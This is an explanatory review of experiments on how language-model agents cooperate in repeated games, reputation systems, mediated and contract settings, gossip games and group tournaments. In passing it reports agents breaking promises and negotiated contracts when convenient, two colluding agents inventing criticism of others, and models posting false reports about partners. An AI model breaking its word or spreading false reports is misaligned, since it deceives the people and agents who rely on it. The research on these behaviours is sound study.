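Tewolde and colleagues report the averages in the last column below. The scores for single games are derived from the average payoffs in their paper.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
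| Reputation, deeper histories | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts have the highest average, but they lead mainly in the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition, mediators and contracts score close together, and in the trust game repetition scores highest. The standard errors on the averages (0.141 for repetition, 0.082 for mediators and 0.037 for contracts) reflect differences between only four games, so the order of these three could easily change with another set of games. Reputation was more consistently weak, scoring below the other three mechanisms in every game.

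Repetition may work poorly in the public goods game because players can't punish one free-rider without also hurting the third player. If a player stops contributing as punishment, the third player may stop as well. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also tended to defect in the opening round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma.

GPT-4o is the main exception. Without a mechanism, it cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed only about 20% of the time. Its partners exploited this cooperation, leaving it with a score of −0.132, worse than if everyone had defected. It also did worst with mediators, scoring 0.243. In some replies it worked out that delegating was dominant, then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Qwen3-30B also often failed to delegate. Tewolde and colleagues attribute the gap between mediators and contracts to these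 two models, since players who have signed a good contract face an easier choice.

Under contracts, the average does not show the large transfers between players. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's standard error in that game is 0.62 points, so a few very bad deals probably explain much of the loss. The group still scored 0.88 in that game because a contract only moves points between players, so an agent's owner can do badly even when the group does well.

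As a check, the models also played a stag hunt, in which neither player gains by abandoning mutual cooperation but a lone cooperator does badly. The ranking of the mechanisms was almost reversed. Models averaged 4.96 points out of a possible 5 with reputation and 4.33 with contracts, the lowest average of any mechanism. With contracts, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did little or no better than without any mechanism. Contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. The stag hunt result also suggests that models can handle the reputation prompt when they have no temptation to defect.

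### Why reputation worked so badly

In the reputation setting, models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history. This looks like a failure of indirect reciprocity, because a good record should make a partner more attractive than no record. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had just defected.

The comparison is confounded, though, because partners have no history only in the first round. By the time a model meets someone who has just cooperated, other players may have cheated it, and the same partner may have defected two rounds earlier. Models may have become warier of everyone as the game went on. Testing whether they discount good records would require showing the same model partners with different histories in the same round.

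The public goods game shows how this wariness could arise. Apart from the two Gemini versions, models free-rode in 50% to 100% of opening moves. The Gemini versions contributed more at first and earned 0.95 and 0.99 points when models saw the deeper histories, slightly less than they would have earned if every model had defected. Qwen3-30B earned the most, 1.15 points. A reputation system that leaves early contributors worse off than free-riders gives newcomers little reason to contribute.

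Tewolde's later essay, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that models find reputation hard to interpret. A contract states the new incentives outright, whereas a player with only a history must predict what the partner will do and decide how to respond. Another model, acting as judge, found that 58% of the reasoning under reputation mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions, a uniquely high rate. The players also had no way to agree on when a defection counts as justified punishment. Tewolde notes that a system with an explicit norm might have done better, so the result counts only against two particular reputation designs.

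The deeper histories were meant to help players tell punishment from cheating, but they lowered the average score from 0.321 to 0.227. The extra text may have distracted the models. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, cooperated 99% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma when it saw one past round and 25% when it saw eighty. Gemma and Llama models in the same test stayed at 100%. Length alone seems unlikely to explain CoopEval's poor scores, because CoopEval shows three rounds and GPT-OSS-20B still cooperated 95% of the time with that many. Nesting one agent's history inside another's may be a bigger problem.

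Tewolde and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that reputation worked better when the probability of another round (δ) was lower. In the prisoner's dilemma without deeper histories, the score fell from 0.54 at δ = 0.7 to 0.41 at 0.8 and 0.32 at 0.9, though in theory it should rise. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, because the first round carries about 30% of the weight at δ = 0.7 and only a little over 10% at 0.9. If models cooperate most before anyone has a record, a lower δ raises the score even if no model changes its behaviour.

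### Selection among models

Users may switch to whichever agents earn the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which strategies that earn more become more common. The six models started with equal shares of a population. At each of 1,000 steps, the program multiplied each model's share by e raised to the power of 0.1 times its average payoff against the current population, then rescaled the shares to add up to 1.

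In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, selection works against cooperation when nothing else changes. If a share x of the population always cooperates and the rest always defect, a cooperator earns 2x on average and a defector earns 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x. Defectors earn 1 more whatever the value of x, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by about 10% at every step. From an even split, fewer than one in 20,000 are cooperators after 100 steps. Average earnings fall from 1.5 to almost 1, even though each user who switched from cooperating to defecting earned more by doing so.

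A contract with t = 2 reverses this. Cooperators earn 2 and defectors earn 1 whatever the mix, so cooperators take over from any starting share. With the mediator described above, delegators earn 1 + x when a share x delegates, and defectors earn 1. Delegators also spread, but slowly while they are rare.

Repetition depends on the starting point. Suppose a share x plays grim trigger and the rest always defect, with δ = 0.8. Weighting rounds as CoopEval does, a grim-trigger player averages 2 points a round against its own kind and 0.8 against a defector. A defector averages 1.4 against grim trigger and 1 against another defector. Grim trigger earns more when

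2x + 0.8(1 − x) > 1.4x + (1 − x),

which simplifies to x > 1/4. Above a quarter, reciprocators spread, and below it they die out.

In the simulated populations without a mechanism, selection lowered the score from 0.072 to 0.021 as GPT-4o, the only frequent cooperator, disappeared. The score rose from 0.587 to 0.992 with repetition, from 0.695 to 1.000 with mediators, and from 0.801 to 0.999 with contracts. This comparison excludes reputation because the method needs a payoff for each fixed match-up, and players in the reputation games change partners constantly.

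Near-perfect cooperation after selection is a weaker result than it sounds, because the simulation reuses payoffs that the six models had already earned and changes only how common each model is. No model learns anything. A score of 1.000 means that the surviving models cooperate with each other once the weaker players are gone. The simulation also doesn't test agents built specifically to exploit the mechanism, and Tewolde lists that test as ongoing work.

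An agent can also do well early on because of partners that selection later removes. In one public goods simulation with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end.

### Did the instruction cause the defection?

CoopEval tells models to maximise points in every condition, so the baseline of 0.072 may reflect obedience to that instruction more than the models' disposition. The best evidence for this comes from Pal and colleagues, who found that a similar instruction turned three cooperative models into near-constant defectors. When they instead wrote "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare", all five models played forgiving strategies. Ye and colleagues likewise found that moral language in the game's instructions raised cooperation with the payoffs unchanged.

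This evidence comes from repeated games, where a player that wants points often has good reason to cooperate. So the sentence Pal and colleagues used did more than make models calculate, and it seems to have led three of them to treat "maximise" as a cue to defect. In CoopEval's repeated prisoner's dilemma, models given a similar instruction cooperated 77% of the time. Reasoning can't fully explain the difference, because Gemini 3 Flash also scored 0.77 without it. In CoopEval, players were also told that their partners would see their moves and that this "may influence their decisions", which hints at reciprocity in a way that Pal and colleagues' prompt did not.

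Models can also defect without being told to maximise anything, as o1 usually did in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. The instruction therefore probably accounts for much of the defection in some models and little of it in others. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* repeated the CoopEval baseline with nine models and again found that all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. But Tewolde is one of its two lead authors, so it isn't an independent check on the prompt. The same games still need to be run without the instruction to measure its effect, which would be easy to do.

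This objection doesn't undermine the comparison between mechanisms, because every condition used the same instruction. Tewolde also has a good reason for using it, since whoever runs a platform where agents meet can't assume that every owner has told their agent to be kind. A mechanism therefore ought to work with agents that pursue only points. But the mechanisms may add much less for agents that would have cooperated anyway.

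### Who enforces the deal

In CoopEval, a program calculates the payoffs, so a defector can't withhold the 2 points it owes and a mediator can't depart from its published plan. Two strangers on the internet don't automatically have such a program. If payment is voluntary and the players never meet again, a lone defector does best by keeping all 3 of its points. Both players can foresee this, so they still face the original dilemma despite the contract.

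A penalty can deter defection even if it isn't always enforced. If the defector has to pay t with probability e, the expected payment is et, and a player that cares only about average points will cooperate when et exceeds 1. Enforcement therefore has to work more than half the time when t = 2, but only more than one time in five when t = 5. Larger penalties can make up for weak enforcement, provided the defector has the money and someone can tell what it did. That is much harder to tell when an agent has delivered a mediocre piece of research than when it has chosen between A0 and A1.

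Language-model agents do not reliably keep their word without enforcement. In the experiments of *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), agents made non-binding public announcements before one-shot games and readily broke their promises when it served their interests. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) similarly reports that agents negotiated contracts in ordinary language and then violated them when convenient. Forbidding violations in the prompt, or giving the agents a reason to protect a continuing relationship, made violations less common but often substantially reduced what the contracts earned.

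Cooperation between agents that know they are similar needs no enforcement. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* compared this approach with CoopEval's mechanisms and found that it ranked among the top three. But Gemini and Claude models responded even to similarity scores that were pure noise, and GPT-5.4 mini defected however high the score was. An agent that trusts an arbitrary score is easy to fool, so someone would still have to vouch for the score.

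### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

CoopEval's contracts are a few integers chosen by vote. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a benchmark in which agents bargain over terms in conversation. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares. A player gives up a chip of the matching colour for each square it enters. Each starts with 14 chips of its own colour, 2 green chips for the neutral start and goal squares, and none of the other player's colour. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for every chip left over, or nothing if it doesn't get there.

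Players can promise to pay for each other's later moves. Breaking a promise saves a chip worth 5 points, so a player who has already received help is tempted to give none back. The game is played once, and each model played a copy of itself. Without contracts, players broke 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then gave players up to eight turns to negotiate a contract before anyone moved. They tested three kinds:

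- In a coded trading contract, another model turned the conversation into a list of squares that each player would pay for. The program transferred the chips automatically, and a player who couldn't pay scored zero.
- In a natural-language trading contract, the conversation itself was the contract, and the other model decided at every turn whether it covered the move.
- In a points contract, players agreed to hand over up to 20 points on reaching the goal.

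Coded trading contracts raised the players' combined reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with a coded contract, 61% without a contract, and 46% with a natural-language contract.

The coded and natural-language trading contracts both covered an average of about 1.3 of the two squares each player needed, so coverage doesn't explain why the natural-language contracts failed. Players still had to trade for the rest, and they agreed 1.4 further trades per game with a coded contract but only 0.7 with a natural-language one. When agents with natural-language contracts turned down a trade, they cited the existing contract as the reason 94% of the time. They seem to have concluded from a vague, incomplete agreement that they had already arranged enough.

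On another set of boards, Red could reach the goal alone but Blue needed help. Coded trading contracts raised Blue's average reward by 68% and left Red's about the same. Red had the stronger position, but in 49% of these contracts each player agreed to cover an equal number of squares. If Red's own route is already a shortest one, covering one of Blue's squares in return for Blue covering one of Red's leaves Red with exactly the chips it would have had alone. The trade improves the joint result, but a player trying to maximise its own score should not accept it.

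Points contracts were far less equal. On 39% of these boards, only one player was to receive anything from the other, and when Red made take-it-or-leave-it offers, it gained an average of 7.4 points from the deal. The same models can therefore look generous or grasping depending on whether they bargain over squares or points. The exact percentages are provisional, because most combinations of model, board and contract had only one run and none of the models was a leading model by 2026. The experiment also never paired different models, so it doesn't show how an agent that shares equally would fare against one that doesn't.

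## Reputation among partners who do not meet again

Reputation can work without the enforcer that a contract needs, as long as later partners act on what they learn about an agent. It was the weakest mechanism in CoopEval, but in other experiments agents that never met the same partner twice cooperated almost every time. The effect of reputation therefore depends heavily on what agents learn about each other and in what form.

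### When a good record is worth its cost

Suppose that agents play a donor game in which the donor can give up c to provide the recipient with a benefit b. Partners never meet twice, agents alternate between the two roles, and every donor gives unless it knows that the recipient refused to give the last time it was the donor. Let q be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record.

An agent that gives now pays c and receives b on its next turn. An agent that refuses pays nothing, but its next donor knows about the refusal with probability q and refuses too, so it expects (1 − q)b. Giving is better when

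b − c > (1 − q)b,

which simplifies to q > c/b. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, write the condition as qb > c and cite a 1998 paper by Nowak and Sigmund for it.

If helping takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 5 (c = 1, b = 5), a selfish agent does better by helping only when donors know more than one record in five. If they know half, refusing saves 1 point but loses 2.5 on average. With b = 2, as in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, the threshold rises to one half. If donors then know only 40% of records (q = 0.4), refusing saves 1 point and loses only 0.8 on average, so a selfish agent would refuse. If the next turn comes only with probability δ, the condition becomes δq > c/b, so with b = 2 and δ = 0.8 donors need to know more than 62.5% of records.

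The condition assumes that other donors already reward good records. As with repetition, universal refusal is also an equilibrium.

### Whether refusing a bad actor counts as good

The strategy above uses image scoring, which rates a donor only by whether it gave. A donor who meets a known refuser is supposed to refuse, but doing so puts a refusal on its own record. As before, refusing saves the donor c but loses it qb, so a selfish donor does better by helping the refuser whenever q > c/b. If all donors reason this way, nobody punishes refusers, and refusing becomes advantageous again. Vallinder and Hughes use the term "second-order free riders" for donors who help everyone and leave the punishing to others.

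Reputation can sustain cooperation when observers judge an act partly by the recipient's reputation. According to Vallinder and Hughes, eight types of rule can keep cooperation stable when reputations are either good or bad. Under all eight, a donor with a good reputation keeps it after refusing to help a recipient with a bad one.

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) compared four rules for judging reputations in a simulated population of 100 players, where the recipient of help gained five times what the helper gave up. Players could always help, never help, or help only those with a good reputation, and they tended to copy strategies that earned more. Every rule in the table counts helping a good recipient as good and refusing to help one as bad.

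| Judging rule | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Shunning does worst because a donor that meets a recipient with a bad reputation gets one too, whatever it does, so bad reputations spread through the population. Stern judging does best because it gives donors a reason to punish refusers rather than help them.

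These figures assume that everyone agrees on everyone's reputation. When players held private opinions, stern judging did very badly. Suppose a donor helps a recipient whom one observer thinks is good and another thinks is bad. Under stern judging, the first observer approves of the donor and the second disapproves, so their disagreement about the recipient leads to a disagreement about the donor. Under image scoring both approve, because the rule ignores the recipient's reputation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes the same weakness in the eight stable rules, citing a 2018 analysis by Hilbe and colleagues in which those rules could lose their stability once observers had different information.

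### How language models judge

Pires and colleagues also tested which of these rules language models use. They gave 21 models 43,200 short scenarios in which a donor either helped or refused to help someone. Each scenario assigned the model a prior opinion of the recipient and asked whether the donor was good or bad. The scenarios varied the favour, such as money or food, and the people's names.

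Every model except Llama 2 7B, which is small and old, judged it good to help a good person and bad to refuse one. For bad recipients, most models fell between image scoring and simple standing. They judged it good to help a bad person but differed on whether refusing was acceptable. In most families, newer and larger models leaned more towards judging refusal acceptable. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 had no consistent rule for bad recipients.

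When Pires and colleagues put the models' own judgements into the simulation, Llama 3.3 70B produced the most cooperation with public reputations and almost none with private ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose judgements resembled image scoring, produced moderate cooperation with both. The better choice of judge therefore depends on whether a platform keeps one shared record or each agent keeps its own notes.

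Asking models to maximise cooperation doesn't reliably lead them to the right rule either. Pires and colleagues gave some models that goal and told them that their judgements could affect others' choices. All of these models moved towards image scoring, which works well when reputations are private but worse than simple standing or stern judging when they are public. The judgements of nearly all the models studied also varied with the gender and apparent cultural background of the names.

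The models in that experiment are now old, but a more recent paper also suggests that models are too lenient. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) analyses games with larger groups and finds that, under the stable cooperative strategies, players help only if every member of the group has a good reputation. It also finds that current language models tended to be too forgiving as judges to prevent exploitation in the long run.

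### Ten generations of donors

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether their agents would develop a rule for judging partners without being given one. Their models date from 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but later experiments borrowed much of the design.

Twelve agents, all running on the same model, started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. In each round, a donor chose how much to give up, and the recipient received twice that amount. Agents swapped roles every round, never met the same partner twice, and didn't know how many rounds there would be.

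A donor saw a short chain of past behaviour. In one example prompt, the recipient had given 60% of its resources to a second agent in the last round, the second agent had given 50% to a third in the round before, and the third had given 50% to a fourth before that. Like CoopEval's deeper histories, the chain helps a donor tell whether a recipient gave little because it was stingy or because it was punishing its partner.

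Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy before playing. After the last round, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own modified versions. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times for each model.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably became more cooperative on average. In its best run, the share of resources that agents gave away rose by about 4.35% per generation, compared with a rise of 1.23% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and a fall of 1.65% for GPT-4o. In sample strategies, Claude's opening gift rose from 40% in the first generation to 62% in the tenth, while GPT-4o's fell from 20% to 6%. GPT-4o was far more generous in Li and Shirado's public goods game, where the prompt set no goal of maximising points.

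The earnings charts in Vallinder and Hughes (2025), the shorter conference version of the work, have axes that run to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. These gaps greatly exaggerate how differently the models behaved, because an agent that receives a lot can give a lot in the next round, and the gains compound. The average agent finishes with about 170 units if every agent always gives 40%, and with about 5,400 if every agent always gives 80%.

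Cooperation among Claude agents took off in only three of five runs. The first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average in those runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that groups starting below some threshold end up in mutual defection. This fits the theory, but five runs are too few to locate the threshold.

Selection may have made giving harder than in the textbook game. The prompt told agents that the best-performing half would survive, so every gift also helped a rival. Claude's agents still tended to reward generosity. In Claude's best run, the survivors were the more generous agents in six generations, compared with two for GPT-4o.

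When Vallinder and Hughes shortened the chain to only the recipient's last gift, Claude improved less and Gemini no longer improved. Longer histories therefore helped in this game but hurt in CoopEval. One possible reason is that three percentages in a row are much easier to use than CoopEval's nested histories. Agents had also decided in advance how they would use the chain.

In a variant of the game, donors could spend x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's units. Claude agents did this in only 0.06% of encounters, yet they finished richer on average than in the game without this option. Gemini agents did it in 14.29% of encounters and became much poorer.

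### Learning to judge from rewards

Agents can also learn by trial and error how to judge one another. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained small neural networks, not language models, in groups of ten. Each agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, starting at 0. At each of 50 steps, it combines its neighbours' scores with its own, plays a donor game or a coin-collecting game with a randomly chosen partner, and updates that partner's score based on their last two encounters. In the coin game, an agent gets 1 point for taking any coin, but the partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour.

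Song and colleagues report that when agents trained against each other on several kinds of social network, shared judging rules and cooperation emerged together, even though nobody told the agents that a high score is good.

The claim that agents learn the rules entirely from the rewards of the game is a little too strong. The training objective also penalises agents for departing from the average opinion of their neighbours, so it builds in some of the agreement that a reputation system needs. Random pairing also allows the same two agents to meet again, so direct reciprocity may account for part of the cooperation.

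### Gossip in words

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) objects that the agents in Vallinder and Hughes's earlier work get their information from a central record, which strangers often don't have. It also objects that the game has a fixed end, so selfish agents should never give. This second objection is weaker than it sounds, because Vallinder and Hughes hid the number of rounds from their agents, so the agents couldn't reason backwards from the last one.

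Zhu and colleagues replaced the record with gossip. Only the recipient sees what the donor did. It then posts a public message in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and later donors can read all the messages. If the messages are true and donors refuse anyone with a reported defection, an agent that always gives can expect

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²),

where γ is the discount factor, meaning how much a point in the next round is worth compared with a point now. This is positive when γ > c/b, the earlier condition with γ in place of q. Without gossip, refusing is always better, because nobody else ever finds out.

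Each group in the experiment had nine agents, with c = 1, b = 5 and γ = 0.99. The prompt described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. The table shows how often donors gave, averaged over five runs.

| Model | No gossip, no stated end | Gossip, no stated end | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0% | 100% | 0% |
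| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Gossip raised giving in all eight models, but in most of them only when the game had no known end. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow the incentives, while chat models often cooperate when it doesn't benefit them. The evidence for the claim about chat models comes mostly from GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek-V3.1, the only model they tested with thinking both on and off, followed the incentives about equally well in both modes. Thinking did help it in a prisoner's dilemma version of the game with gossip, raising cooperation from 68% to 100%.

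The prompts made the incentive obvious. Donors in games with gossip were told that the message about them would be permanently logged and visible to all future agents, while donors in games without it were told that nobody else would observe their action. The games were also short, and each agent made only four decisions about giving. Nine agents form only 36 pairs, so a game in which no pair meets twice has to stop after 36 meetings, despite the prompt's wording about continuing indefinitely.

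In a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers, gossip took the form of customer reviews. DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers with thinking on chose high quality 11% of the time without reviews and 99% with them.

### Why the designs give such different results

An agent has much less to gain from a good reputation in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma than in the gossip game. If every donor knows the recipient's record, an agent that refuses in CoopEval saves 1 point and loses 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on the next turn. In the gossip game it saves 1 and loses 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. The agent in CoopEval can easily lose its smaller gain if its partners misread the record.

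Stakes probably aren't the whole explanation. Vallinder and Hughes also tried multipliers of 1.5 and 3, and Claude still improved over the generations while GPT-4o still declined.

The form of the information also affects cooperation. A message that criticises a donor contains a judgement, while a list of past moves leaves each reader to form one. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0 without saying which was good, cooperation dropped sharply. Even after learning which number was good, several models still did worse than with written messages.

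Finally, both donor-game experiments filled each group with copies of one model, and copies are likely to judge alike. CoopEval mixed six models, and the work on private opinions shows that a judging rule can fail badly when judges disagree. Running the gossip game with mixed models and b = 2 would help separate these explanations. Models may also differ from people here. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Dufwenberg and colleagues suggesting that people give more under indirect than direct reciprocity.

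### False reports and new names

Gossip is only as reliable as the agents who write it. In the proof by Zhu and colleagues, recipients tell the truth because their own payoff doesn't depend on what they write. This leaves them indifferent between honesty and lying, so even a small bribe or grudge could lead them to lie.

Some reports were false even though no attacker was involved. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when he had refused to give. Qwen3-235B accused a donor of defecting when he had given, and advised others not to help him. These two models also had the lowest rates of giving in the gossip column, though Zhu and colleagues don't show that false messages were the cause.

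In a further experiment, two colluding agents always refused to give, praised each other and made up criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders, because they compared the messages with their own experience and stopped helping the colluders. This is encouraging, but liars who never give are fairly easy to spot. An agent that gave most of the time and lied only about its competitors would be a harder test.

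Agents in these experiments also kept one name throughout. If they could instead buy a new name for k, and donors gave newcomers the benefit of the doubt, an agent would never lose more than k from a bad record. It would therefore gain by refusing to donate whenever k is less than c, even if every donor knew every record. Donors could protect themselves by distrusting newcomers, but this would hurt the honest ones. They might also judge strangers by their group, which the logs in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) list next to each agent's individual record.

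### A partner's reputation, conduct and face

Reputation can also influence an agent that has no reputation of its own to protect. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner. Each player got 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the other player got 2.

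The experimenters varied the partner's description, strategy and facial expressions. Before the first round, they described the partner to the model as cooperative, competitive or unknown, supposedly based on a questionnaire. The partner's script was either generous, rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection, or extortionate, cooperating just enough to keep the model cooperating while scoring higher than it. After each round, the model also saw a picture of the partner's face. A cooperative partner looked happy after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the model, and a competitive partner did the reverse. A third kind of partner kept a neutral face throughout.

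The first study ran 702 games with each of Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and all three factors affected cooperation. On average, the models cooperated 54.6% of the time with partners who had cooperative faces and 43.6% with those who had competitive ones. The second study ran 180 games with each of three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. These models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. They cooperated 61.9% of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 41.5% with those who had a bad one. Faces had no significant effect overall.

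Reputation had an effect even though the label carried no information. Partners followed the same scripts whatever their supposed reputation, and the models could observe up to 19 rounds of their actual behaviour. Part of the effect may come from self-reinforcing early mistakes, since a model that defects first against a "competitive" partner can provoke the defection it expected.

The comparison between generations is less reliable. The newer models had to explain every decision, while the older ones did not in the main runs, and the two sets differ in many ways besides reasoning. The older models also seem to have understood the task less well. In a control game where cooperating was the better choice whatever the partner did, they cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer models always did.

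In the last round against generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the reputation was bad, it cooperated more when the partner's face had looked cooperative. A selfish player would ignore both cues in that round. De Melo and colleagues point out that a counterparty that knows which model it faces could time its own defection accordingly.

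## A tournament between competing groups

People often cooperate with strangers they don't expect to meet again, even when nobody else will hear of it. One explanation is that our ancestors lived in small groups and met the same people repeatedly, so people instinctively treat a new acquaintance as the possible start of a long relationship. Those who wrongly took someone for a passing stranger could lose a valuable partner, while those who made the opposite mistake only wasted a favour, so evolution favoured people who erred towards cooperation. Another explanation is that groups competed, and groups of cooperators beat groups of selfish people.

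Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues argue in *Super-additive cooperation* (2024) that neither repetition nor group competition reliably explains cooperation alone, but that the two work together. They call the result super-additive because the combination produces more cooperation than the sum of the separate effects.

### Why repetition or competition alone may fail

In their simulations, two players each start with 1 unit. One gives any part of it to the other, who receives double, and the other then does the same in return. A strategy consists of an opening gift and a rule for responding to the partner's last gift. Suppose the rule is a straight line, so that a player gives a in response to nothing and b in response to a full unit. If two players with the same rule keep playing, their gifts approach

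a/(1 + a − b).

Escalators, who give more than their partner gave whenever they can (for example, a = 0.2, b = 1), end up giving everything. De-escalators (a = 0, b = 0.8) end up giving nothing. "Ambiguous" reciprocators (a = 0.2, b = 0.8) raise small gifts and cut large ones, and end up giving half.

When the simulated groups had only repetition, escalators often took over at first. Once everyone gives everything, how a player would respond to a smaller gift hardly matters, so that response drifts at random. Suppose a player reduces its gift by m for every unit its partner holds back. A partner who holds back h in each round saves h and loses 2mh, so it gains by holding back when m is below 1/2. If escalators drift into being this forgiving, ambiguous reciprocators can invade, and de-escalators then replace them. Cooperation survived only when Efferson and colleagues ruled out ambiguous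 strategies. Raising the number of interactions from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

Group competition alone supported cooperation only when migration between groups was rare, the richer group was very likely to win, and migration came before the game. This order kept the gains from cooperation in the group until the contest. Without these conditions, groups became too similar or migrants carried the gains away. A cooperative group could also waste its advantage by competing against its own equally cooperative offshoots.

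When repetition and competition between groups are combined, repetition makes cooperation possible, and competition favours the groups where cooperation hasn't broken down. Differences between groups made up only about 4–7% of the total variation in strategies, but this was enough for competition to have an effect. The combination produced high cooperation under a much wider range of conditions than either mechanism alone, though not in every case. It also produced a different strategy for outsiders, who received small opening gifts and de-escalating responses.

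### A one-shot game in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues compared these predictions with the behaviour of people from two horticultural groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka. The groups lived about 30 km apart, and nobody remembered any hostilities between them. Each participant received five kina, about half a high daily wage for a labourer, and played a single game with the same doubling rule. The second mover chose a return gift for every possible amount before learning what the first mover had sent. Partners were anonymous, but each knew the other's group.

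First movers gave more to partners from their own group. The estimated odds of a larger gift were about six times higher for the 36 first movers with an in-group partner than for the 37 with an out-group partner. Second movers escalated with in-group partners and de-escalated with out-group partners.

The second movers' responses are the more informative result. Many theories predict favouritism towards one's own group, but only the combined simulations reliably produced this pair of responses. The experiment can't establish how the behaviour arose, because people could have learned norms with the same effect while growing up. The theory also doesn't predict kindness to strangers in general, since it predicts low initial gifts to outsiders.

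Rivalry can also change behaviour without any evolution. Stringhi, Albertazzi and Gil-Gallen, in *Unity Through Rivalry*, had 94 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a 0.75 chance of another round. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation with their payoffs when that chance is at least 0.72. About half of the participants also competed alongside their partner against another pair, but winning earned them no extra money. Cooperation in the first round with a new partner was 54.9% with the contest and 38.7% without it. Over all rounds, the rates were 36.2% and 31.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The partner was always a team-mate, so this is evidence about cooperation within a team.

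### How the agents' tournament worked

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested whether combining repetition and team rivalry would raise cooperation among language-model agents. The study used three small open models with reasoning modes: Qwen3 14B, Phi-4 reasoning and Cogito 14B. Each tournament had six agents, all running on the same model, and each condition was repeated five times per model. In the two conditions with teams, the agents formed two teams of three.

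| Condition | Opponents | Matches | Goal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated interaction | All five other agents | 15 | Highest personal score |
| Group competition | The three agents on the other team | 9 | Highest group score |
| Both | All five others, including two team-mates | 15 | Highest group and personal score |

The prompt called cooperation "action_a" and defection "action_b". It listed payoffs of 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one agent defected, 5 for the defector and 0 for the victim. (The paper's payoff table instead lists 0 for mutual defection and −1 for the victim.) A match could last several rounds, but either agent could leave after any round. Each agent had a total budget of rounds that was too small to play every match to its full length. An agent could therefore leave to save rounds as well as to punish a defector.

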